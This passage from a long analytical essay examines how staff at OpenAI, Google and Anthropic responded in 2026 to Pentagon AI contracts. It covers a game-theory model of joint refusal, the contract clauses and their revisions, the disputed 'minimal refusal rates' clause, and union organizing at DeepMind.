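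Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other organizations thought the employees were defending the wrong party. They filed a brief supporting neither side and argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude in targeting was unlawful. Anyone who agrees with them will see the two red lines as a poor basis for solidarity, because the lines leave out the military use of AI that was already happening.

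Microsoft filed a brief asking for a pause in the designation. It cited OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as evidence that Anthropic could reach one too. Google did not file a brief, although Turner sent its lawyers several memos urging them to, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google in every future negotiation.

### Why it could matter where others stand

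The letter's signers believed that the Pentagon was negotiating with each company separately and relying on each one's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. They meant the letter to create common knowledge, which they described as "shared understanding and solidarity".

A simple game shows when this works. Suppose Google and OpenAI must each accept or refuse the Pentagon's clause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers stand for how much a company's management values each outcome, counting money, reputation and everything else. If both refuse, each gets 3. If both accept, each gets 2. A company that refuses alone gets 0, because it loses the business and the rival builds the system anyway. The numbers are invented, but their order matters, especially where the value of accepting alone falls.

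Suppose first that accepting is worth 2 to a company whether its rival accepts or refuses. Let *p* be Google's estimate of the probability that OpenAI will refuse. Refusing is worth 3 to Google if OpenAI also refuses and 0 if it accepts, or 3*p* on average. Google should refuse if 3*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.5, refusing is worth only 1.5 and Google accepts, although it would prefer that both refused. If its estimate rises to 0.8, refusing is worth 2.4 and Google refuses.

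In this version the signers were right, because both companies want to refuse together and only doubt about each other stops them. Google also has to consider what OpenAI believes, because OpenAI will refuse only if it is at least two-thirds sure that Google will too. A private assurance from one company may therefore not be enough, whereas both can see a public letter.

Now suppose that accepting alone is worth 4, because the company that accepts gets the contract and also its rival's place in the market. Google then gets 4 from accepting if OpenAI refuses and 2 if OpenAI accepts, or 2 + 2*p* on average. Refusing is still worth 3*p*. Google would refuse only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if Google is certain that OpenAI will refuse, it gets 4 by accepting and only 3 by refusing. OpenAI reasons in the same way, so both accept and get 2, although both would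 have preferred the 3 from refusing together.

Telling the companies about each other's intentions can't help here. If the letter convinces Google that OpenAI will refuse, Google learns only that the whole contract is available. The payoffs have to change, and staff can change them by making acceptance harm the company, for example by resigning, refusing to work on the project or damaging its reputation with recruits.

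If staff at both companies can reduce an employer's payoff from accepting by 1.5, that payoff falls to 2.5 when one company accepts alone and 0.5 when both accept.

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Accepting alone pays 2 | Accepting alone pays 4 | Accepting alone pays 4, with staff cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse | Accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | Refuse | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
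| Accept | Accept | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Joint refusal is now stable, because a company that expects its rival to refuse gets 3 by refusing and 2.5 by accepting. Joint acceptance is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to accept gets 0.5 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Staff have made accepting worse for both companies, but not by enough to make either refuse alone. The outcome again depends on what each company expects the other to do, and Google should refuse if it thinks the probability that OpenAI will refuse is above 1/2.

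More generally, if the cost is *c*, a company should refuse when *p* is above 2 − *c*. If *c* is below 1, no level of trust is enough. If it is between 1 and 2, staff need both the cost and the shared expectation, and a higher cost lowers the expectation required. If it is above 2, the company refuses whatever its rival does.

Staff at both companies also have to impose the loss, unless it is very large at one. If only Google's staff impose the loss of 1.5, OpenAI accepts whatever Google does, and Google then accepts too, because accepting gives it 0.5 and refusing gives it 0. So well-organized staff at one company can hurt their employer without changing its decision if nobody is organized at the rival.

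### Which version the events resemble

OpenAI's behavior fits the second version better. In the first version, a company that is certain its rival will refuse also refuses. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had refused, because Amodei had done so in public. According to Nolan, it still reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Anthropic's exclusion had made that agreement more valuable, because the Pentagon now had six months to replace a model it used widely.

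There are two reasons for doubt. OpenAI maintained that its contract protected the same red lines, so its managers may not have thought they were accepting what Anthropic had refused. And Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed earlier that week to supply its models for classified work. If OpenAI was watching xAI rather than Anthropic, it already knew that a rival had agreed, and accepting would have been its best choice in the first version too. But the Pentagon kept negotiating with Google and OpenAI after xAI agreed, so it evidently did not consider xAI enough, and a joint refusal by the others would still have hurt it somewhat.

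The government was also changing the payoffs, because a supply-chain risk designation makes refusing alone worse than losing a contract. If the payoff for refusing alone is −2 instead of 0, a company in the first version needs to be 80% sure that its rival will also refuse, up from 67%. In the third column of payoffs, with a staff cost of 1.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. The designation therefore weakened the letter's effect on companies other than Anthropic, whatever the letter did for their confidence in each other. The best argument for the signers' strategy is that the government would find it much harder to punish several large suppliers at once.

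Anthropic refused although it expected to be alone. In the game, a company does so if it would lose more than 2 by accepting. Amodei's convictions probably explain most of that loss, but his staff may have mattered too. O'Brien noted that if Amodei gave way, he could lose the trust of talented people who had joined Anthropic because it promised to build AI responsibly. Google and OpenAI also had such people, though they were probably a smaller share of the staff.

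The signers at those companies did little to make it more damaging for their employers to accept the Pentagon's terms. Press reports of the letter mention no promise to resign or stop work if the companies agreed, and by March 10 Nolan could name only one person who had left OpenAI over its contract. Managers might reasonably have inferred that some signers were thinking of leaving, but they had to guess how many.

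Employees who want to make a credible threat also face a game among themselves. Turner considered asking several senior researchers to tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that they would all leave if he signed. He expected that Pichai could break up the group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would still change anything, and would stay. At first, each researcher would leave only if enough others did, as in the first version of the game, but the bonus would make staying more attractive, as in the second.

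## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and its revision

The Pentagon had its own reason to want a second supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, whose software gave the military access to Claude, whether anyone had used the model in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that a model might refuse a request in the middle of the next operation. He then contacted OpenAI, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Michael wanted all the AI companies on "the same exact terms" so that the military would not depend on any one of them.

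On the evening of February 26, a day before Anthropic's deadline, Altman wrote to his staff that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had the same red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). In the same memo, he said he was seeking a deal on classified work that would cover every use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. So Altman was supporting Anthropic's limits but not its refusal, a difference that an employee hoping for a common front could easily have missed.

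On Friday afternoon, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that staff heard the government would let OpenAI run its own "safety stack", the filters and controls between a model and its users, and would not force a model to do something it had refused. The government was also willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. Altman announced the deal a few hours later.

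OpenAI said it had wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the supply-chain risk designation. But Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said OpenAI had accepted the same compromise "that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Whatever Altman intended, the Pentagon could now replace Anthropic more easily, a clear example of the undercutting problem.

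### The first terms and the revision

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, quotes the contract's main clauses. They let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and list limits that mostly refer to existing law. This left the government free to buy Americans' personal data, a gap Amodei had warned about. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised the same concern with Fortune (2026).

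Some OpenAI staff publicly criticized the deal. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think it "was worth it". Another employee, Leo Gao, described the published clauses as "all lawful use" followed by window dressing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that staff and outside analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned employees. Customers reacted too, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

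Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On Monday, March 2, he told staff in an internal post, which he later put on X, that "we shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He did not admit to having accepted the wrong terms. OpenAI published two new clauses the same day, although the two sides had not yet formally signed them.

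| Subject | First text, February 28 | After the revision, March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" surveillance laws | Also no intentional "domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the new limit to prohibit deliberate tracking with such data |
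| Military intelligence agencies | Use allowed within existing law and policy | OpenAI says they would need a new agreement, but has published no clause |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No AI decision where the same rules require human approval | No change |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the law allows | No change |

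The clause on bought data is the biggest improvement. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees, and the disagreement over them helped end its talks with the Pentagon. Yet the Pentagon gave OpenAI this wording within days. Perhaps officials thought it would barely restrict them, or they objected less to the limit than to a company insisting on it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

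### What OpenAI could enforce

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance terms "a significant improvement" but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, was more doubtful. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she argues that "consistent with applicable laws" probably ties the ban to the Pentagon's own reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" could also exclude from the ban information about Americans that the military picks up while looking for something else. If so, an analyst who asked a model to search foreign messages could receive a great deal of information about Americans without breaking the clause.

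Lawyers also disputed OpenAI's claim that the contract held the Pentagon to today's law even if the law changed. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reply that courts would read the phrase as the law at the time of use. They cite a 1996 Supreme Court case in which regulators had promised savings banks favorable accounting rules that Congress later abolished. The banks' contracts required them to follow applicable law, and the Court took this to include later laws.

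Howard and Versweyveld, who founded a legal technology company, also doubt that any clause could have frozen the law, because a government cannot bargain away its power to legislate. But OpenAI needed only a promise from the Pentagon not to use its models in certain ways, even lawful ones. Contractors restrict how the government uses their products "all the time", as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), and Anthropic had asked for two such restrictions. The objection to OpenAI's wording is stronger for Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress.

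Even a clear promise is useful only if OpenAI can do something about a breach. Repeating the law in a contract has some value, because OpenAI could then claim that the government had broken it. Under ordinary federal rules, though, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to AI companies as "other transactions", flexible agreements outside those rules, so the remedies depend on what each company negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but Tillipman argues that the Pentagon would by then have done whatever OpenAI objected to.

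The safety stack may protect more than the contract's clauses do, because a filter can block a request before any harm is done. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and runs its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other weapons. But it has not published the terms covering what happens if the stack blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon's January memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which relies on the government's tolerance rather than any right to block requests.

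Outsiders could not settle these questions without the full text of the contract. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation, then told a user on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would clarify matters. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded intelligence agencies, since that would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work for the war in Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the clause.

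### How much the staff achieved

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned on March 7, five days after the revision. She had led hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, according to Oreskovic (2026). The Decoder (2026) corrected its own story to say that she was not a researcher and had not led robotics engineering, though many headlines called her OpenAI's robotics chief. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* reported that in a later post she called the matter a governance concern and said OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

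Her resignation came too late to cause the revision, and OpenAI's post on the agreement lists no further changes to the text. Still, people rarely give up a senior job over limits that a competitor first defended, so her resignation is better evidence of a solidarity norm than a signature. One resignation cannot show, however, that colleagues expected this of each other.

Outside and staff pressure together clearly produced the revision. OpenAI presented the original contract language as sufficient on Saturday and was replacing part of it by Monday. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including the cross-company letter and the user boycott. It is difficult to separate the effects of outside and staff pressure because everything happened over one weekend and the staff's public posts were part of the press coverage.

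There is some evidence that staff influenced the revision. Altman explained himself to employees before he explained himself to the public, and OpenAI depends on researchers who could get jobs elsewhere. But outside pressure may also explain the change, since the new clause closed the gap that outside lawyers had identified, and managers could immediately measure the loss of customers who switched to Claude. Google provides a rough comparison. When it agreed to looser terms that spring, hundreds of its staff objected, but it faced less public scrutiny than OpenAI and did not back down. Staff pressure probably helped to get OpenAI's contract revised, but it probably would not have been enough without the customers and the press.

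They got less on the points where they had little outside help. The letter had opposed both surveillance and killing without human oversight, but OpenAI changed only the terms on surveillance. There is no public sign that it let independent lawyers read the contract for employees. At a staff meeting on March 3, Altman said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion of particular operations. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. Management was now also using the risk of being undercut as an argument for keeping the contract. Altman warned that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

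### The principles of July 2026

On July 8, OpenAI published principles for its national security work, which also apply to the Pentagon contract. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions across the company and the hiring of David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. Staff had asked for more deliberation, and this process was more deliberate than February's. It is unknown how much staff comments changed the text.

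The principles protect against surveillance more broadly than the contract clauses do. They cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, while the clauses cover "U.S. persons and nationals", a term that in surveillance law leaves out many people on temporary visas. The principles also rule out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. Neither covers foreigners abroad, although staff had heard in February that foreign surveillance was the hardest issue for OpenAI's leaders.

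OpenAI's position on weapons loosened between February and July. In February its red line was that nobody would use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". In July it ruled out systems that choose and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". Under the July position, people do not have to approve each action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. A commander could therefore approve a mission in advance and let the system pick individual targets within it. OpenAI calls the two positions consistent, but the July wording is closer to the contract, and to the Pentagon's own undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment, than to the red line Altman had given his staff.

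The principles are also company policy, which OpenAI can change, though it has promised to tell staff about changes and share what it learns from individual cases. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate.

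### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

In September, documents from a freedom of information lawsuit raised doubts about what staff had heard before the deal. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a version of the contract that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. Three weeks later, Altman told staff that the government would not make a model do what it had refused to do. The contract's requirement and Altman's assurance could both be true, but the assurance would rarely apply to a model trained to refuse very little.

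OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the signed contract does not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days later that it was not the final text. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. In the contract update of February 27, the section under the same heading is entirely redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether the phrase appears there. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

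Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, which makes the safety stack look less reliable as a protection. OpenAI had presented its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that, under the February 27 terms, these engineers also help the military use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. A section called "System Oversight" might explain what the engineers can do about misuse, but the government redacted all of it.

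### What staff had in November 2023

OpenAI's staff had forced a much larger reversal in 2023. On November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. By November 22, the company had announced Altman's return and a mostly new board.

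More than nine in ten employees signed, so the directors could see that they might soon lose almost all their staff. The number of signers also protected them, since no manager could punish them all. By contrast, the 93 OpenAI employees who had signed the cross-company letter by February 28, 2026, were a small minority and had not threatened to quit.

The staff's 2023 threat to leave was believable because they had somewhere to go. Microsoft had offered Altman a new research group and said it would hire his colleagues. It already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so they could have continued much the same work there. Some employees later told reporters that they had not really wanted to move, but the directors could not safely assume that. In 2026, employees who objected to the contract could apply to Anthropic, but nobody had offered to hire the whole staff.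 Quitting together would also have meant leaving Altman, whom most of them had threatened to follow in 2023.

In 2023 the staff and investors also shared a financial interest. Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back, and employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Both groups would have lost a great deal of money if the company had collapsed. The directors had no such stake and few allies. In 2026 the staff who objected were asking investors to risk government business and perhaps the punishment that Anthropic had received. The two groups shared an interest only in stopping the loss of customers, and the revision went about as far as was needed to calm those customers.

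The demands also differed in how easily staff could tell whether they had been met. Everyone could see whether Altman was chief executive again, but staff who wanted a safer contract had to judge clauses they could not read in full. Colleagues who trusted management could reasonably think the March revision had solved the problem.

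## Google's classified contract and the opposition to it in 2026

Google's staff opposed the same kind of contract as OpenAI's staff, but with less effect. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Google's terms were looser than OpenAI's, and there is no public sign that it has tightened them. In 2018, similar opposition had led Google to give up Project Maven.

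### The end of the weapons pledge

By then Google had already undone its staff's main achievement of 2018. On February 4, 2025, it published new AI Principles that dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and argued that the company had to work with governments if democratic values were to win out. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Google now seems to ask whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

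Google's removal of its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance mattered most at DeepMind. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it promised that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. The laboratory and its founders also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of DeepMind, asked its leaders to deny military customers access to its AI and to create a body to prevent future military use. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reported that four of them said they had received no meaningful response. Google removed its own pledge nine months after the employees' request.

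Hassabis has since insisted that the principles have not changed. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who led the petition to Jeff Dean, answered that a principle has to bind a company before a tempting case arises. Google still turns down some weapons work, and in 2026 it dropped a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. But reviewers who weigh benefits against harms need to know what the customer will do, which they cannot know when the customer works on a classified network.

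### The letter and the contract

Through March 2026, senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo predicting that they would sign one, citing the government's many contracts with Google, the antitrust cases against the company and its record of complying when less was at stake.

Turner also spent his vacation days drafting 25 pages of terms that Google could offer instead. They ruled out targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defense. A review body under the chief scientist would examine contracts, with two of its seven seats going to the cloud division. It could only advise and delay a deal by up to ten days, but each year Google would have to tell its AI staff about any cases in which it had overruled the body. On April 1 Turner sent the draft directly to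 Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an answer. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

On Monday, April 27, more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that without a complete refusal, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post story in News India Times. This demand went further than the two red lines in "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had willingly worked on classified networks. Turner thought the line was in the wrong place but signed because he preferred it to no line at all.

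The letter came too late to affect the decision. Reports that Google had signed appeared the same day, and Turner heard the news shortly before midnight in a Signal group chat.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that this wording creates no obligation Google could enforce. The claim in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* that the deals do not allow those uses was therefore too strong. Google also has no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions about how to use its AI.

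Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, which may weaken its position more than its lack of a veto does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called OpenAI's revised surveillance terms a significant improvement, read the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI had claimed full discretion over its own filters. Bullock found no contractual guarantee against mass surveillance in Google's deal. OpenAI's contract had one, though he warned that unpublished parts of the contract might undo it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

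Managers also reassured staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning its computers would send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Normally the supplier can read such requests and block abuse. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own network, where the company would see none of the requests. He has not seen the installation, but the security rules for such networks require isolation from commercial clouds.

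### Management's reply and the resignations

Google's leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. They did not announce the contract internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest thing to an answer was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not acknowledge the agreement. The researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the contract. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged staff to trust its leadership.

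By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to the same DeepMind researcher. Turner called the deal "Shameful" on X and said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. He resigned in June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

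Dean left in August after 27 years at Google. Turner praised him for honoring the 2018 weapons pledge but acknowledged that no public information links the Pentagon to his departure. Fortune (2026) reported the departure alongside a reorganization in which Hassabis handed over DeepMind's daily operations, which could equally explain the timing. His departure is therefore poor evidence that the contract drove senior people out.

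Two more resignations in October were clearly about military work. AI researcher Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings, or for developing superintelligent AI. He also considered current models "not robust enough" for such use, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Stronger governance and better models might have answered his objections.

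Liguori's objections were broader. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's work for Israel as well as the United States and no longer believed that its technology would do more good than harm. She would have left even if Google had adopted all of Anthropic's red lines. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids, and learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American sit-in protesters in 2024. In February 2026 she co-organized a demonstration outside the London office. The day after news of the Pentagon contract, she stopped work, using sick leave and vacation time.

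The BBC spoke to several others who had recently left or were leaving over military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One current employee expected many people who had joined for the company's original mission to leave and be replaced by recent graduates. If that happens, the resignations will make later protests smaller. Google told the BBC it reviews all public-sector contracts under a consistent process and prevents retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

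The critics have not shown that Google's models choose targets, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes. The article also quotes Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who said that a person reviewing hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time could hardly check them for errors. If she is right, the Pentagon could comply with "appropriate human oversight" and still offer little protection.

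### The union at DeepMind

Staff in London have also sought formal union recognition, which obliges an employer to bargain with a union on behalf of a group of staff. After Google's layoffs in 2023, two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), began a joint campaign for recognition at Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists layoffs, reorganizations, pay and disciplinary procedures as grievances. The unions also took a claim to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputed recognition claims, which published its decision in November 2025. Six months later, Google still recognized no union in Britain.

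Weapons were the main issue at DeepMind. The CWU traces the union drive there to Google's abandoned pledge. Members voted as reports of the Pentagon deal were spreading, and 98% backed seeking recognition. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", according to Fortune (2026). Google had a point, because only existing union members could vote. The 98% is therefore weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 staff the unions wanted to represent.

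The unions sent their request in early May. Staff wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that they also sought an end to all use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

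On May 19 Google refused voluntary union recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. By December 1 union supporters expected a ballot of about 1,200 London staff soon, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

British law recently made such a ballot easier to win. Before April 6, 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole group. In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 yes votes, even if only 600 people voted. Now 301 of those 600 would be enough. The changes, described in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, also removed the need to show beforehand that most workers were likely to support the union. A new right of access helps unions recruit, and in November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

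The organizers could still lose. In November, staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, voted against union recognition by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%. Rockstar's staff had different concerns, but the result shows how much the views of committed members can differ from those of their colleagues.

Winning recognition would not oblige Google to discuss its customers with the union. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. American law also requires employers to bargain over "other terms and conditions of employment", so a US union could argue that these include assignment to a weapons project. DeepMind's managers have used the narrower British list to argue that staff may not bargain over which contracts and technologies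 they work on. Google could voluntarily agree to a right of refusal, and a recognized union would be better placed to press for one, but nobody could order the company to grant it. The union also could not easily help staff elsewhere, because since 1990 British law has given almost no protection to strikes in support of workers at another employer.

The clearest concession so far has come from a resignation rather than from the union. Liguori disclosed that her contract banned her from criticizing Google for life. The Washington Post then found a British contract whose ban on disparaging the company had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Google said that it did not enforce the ban against former employees and had dropped the clause for new staff. Current employees wanted it removed from their contracts too,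 and dozens joined an internal discussion in which some posted emoji alluding to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Steinhorn reports that Google is now looking to amend existing contracts, and she credits Liguori's campaign. Her sources are union supporters, but Google had an obvious reason to act once the clause was in the news. The change would make an employee's departure more useful to those who stay, because former colleagues could describe what they saw with less fear of a lawsuit, but it would not limit any military use of Gemini.

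### Why the staff had less leverage

The two campaigns at Google differed greatly in size.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main staff letter | Over 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of staff | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Resignations | About a dozen within three months | At least four in six months |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the contract |

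Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened employees across the industry. This probably explains some of the silence among Google's ordinary engineers, but it is a weaker explanation at DeepMind, where many of the signers worked. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry about people leaving. Layoffs can also push people to organize. After the cuts of 2023, hundreds of Google's British staff signed letters of concern and interest in unions grew, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google Workers*. But they were defending their jobs, and might not have taken the same risk to object to a customer.

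Automation of engineering work is the newest explanation. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said it was reducing headcounts and making it harder for employees to pressure the company, and Laura Nolan thought companies hoped to replace engineers with AI. No public evidence shows that this affected Google's decision in April. Managers could not yet run Gemini without its researchers, and Liguori argues that no company could withstand a strike because such systems still need constant maintenance. Automation is more of a threat to future campaigns, because it could end the need for many highly skilled people, which Belfield identified in 2020 as one source of workers' bargaining power. Some of DeepMind's union supporters want to organize now for that reason.

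Google's closure of mailing lists and its internal social network is a better-supported explanation for the number of signatures. In 2018 the objectors described Maven on that network, and the news spread to most of the company. In 2026 many employees did not know about the contract or the letter. Turner still gathered about 250 signatures for his petition to Dean, but he had to approach colleagues privately. That works for small groups and is much harder in a company of nearly 200,000 people. The closures do not explain why Pichai could ignore the people who did sign, even though he had once said that he listened to the staff actually working on AI.

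Google could also point to its rivals. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia did so too. But rivals could also have taken the work in 2018, and Google withdrew anyway. The difference in 2026 was that Google was no longer the company in the headlines. OpenAI took most of the blame for accepting the Pentagon's terms, and Google signed two months later, when the subject was no longer new. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had "moved on". This fits what happened at OpenAI, where staff got changes only on the point that customers and outside lawyers were also complaining about.

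Google may have signed out of fear of being treated like Anthropic, but the effect of that fear is hard to measure. Google sells cloud services to many businesses that also work for the government, and a supply-chain risk designation could have frightened them away. Turner had also warned that the government could use the antitrust cases against Google. A federal judge had temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation a month before Google signed, but the case was ongoing, and a cautious lawyer would not have relied on that order.

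Fear of Pentagon punishment can't explain why Google accepted a weaker surveillance clause than OpenAI had. The Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's firmer clause in March without punishing the company, so Google could have asked for the same wording. Fear also doesn't explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Google's leaders had wanted more military business for some time. In 2018, the managers who wanted it had also faced months of press coverage and opposition from several hundred academics and some of the company's leading AI researchers.

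The 2026 campaign had fewer such allies, and it never tested its strongest threat, the resignation of people Google would struggle to replace. Turner built his plan around Dean because he thought Google could not risk losing its chief scientist. He later wrote that Pichai had tried to keep Dean in August, which suggests that he was right about Dean's value. Yet there is no sign that Dean, or anyone else that hard to replace, told Pichai before April 27 that they would leave if he signed.

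## The Pentagon's concerns about AI lab staff

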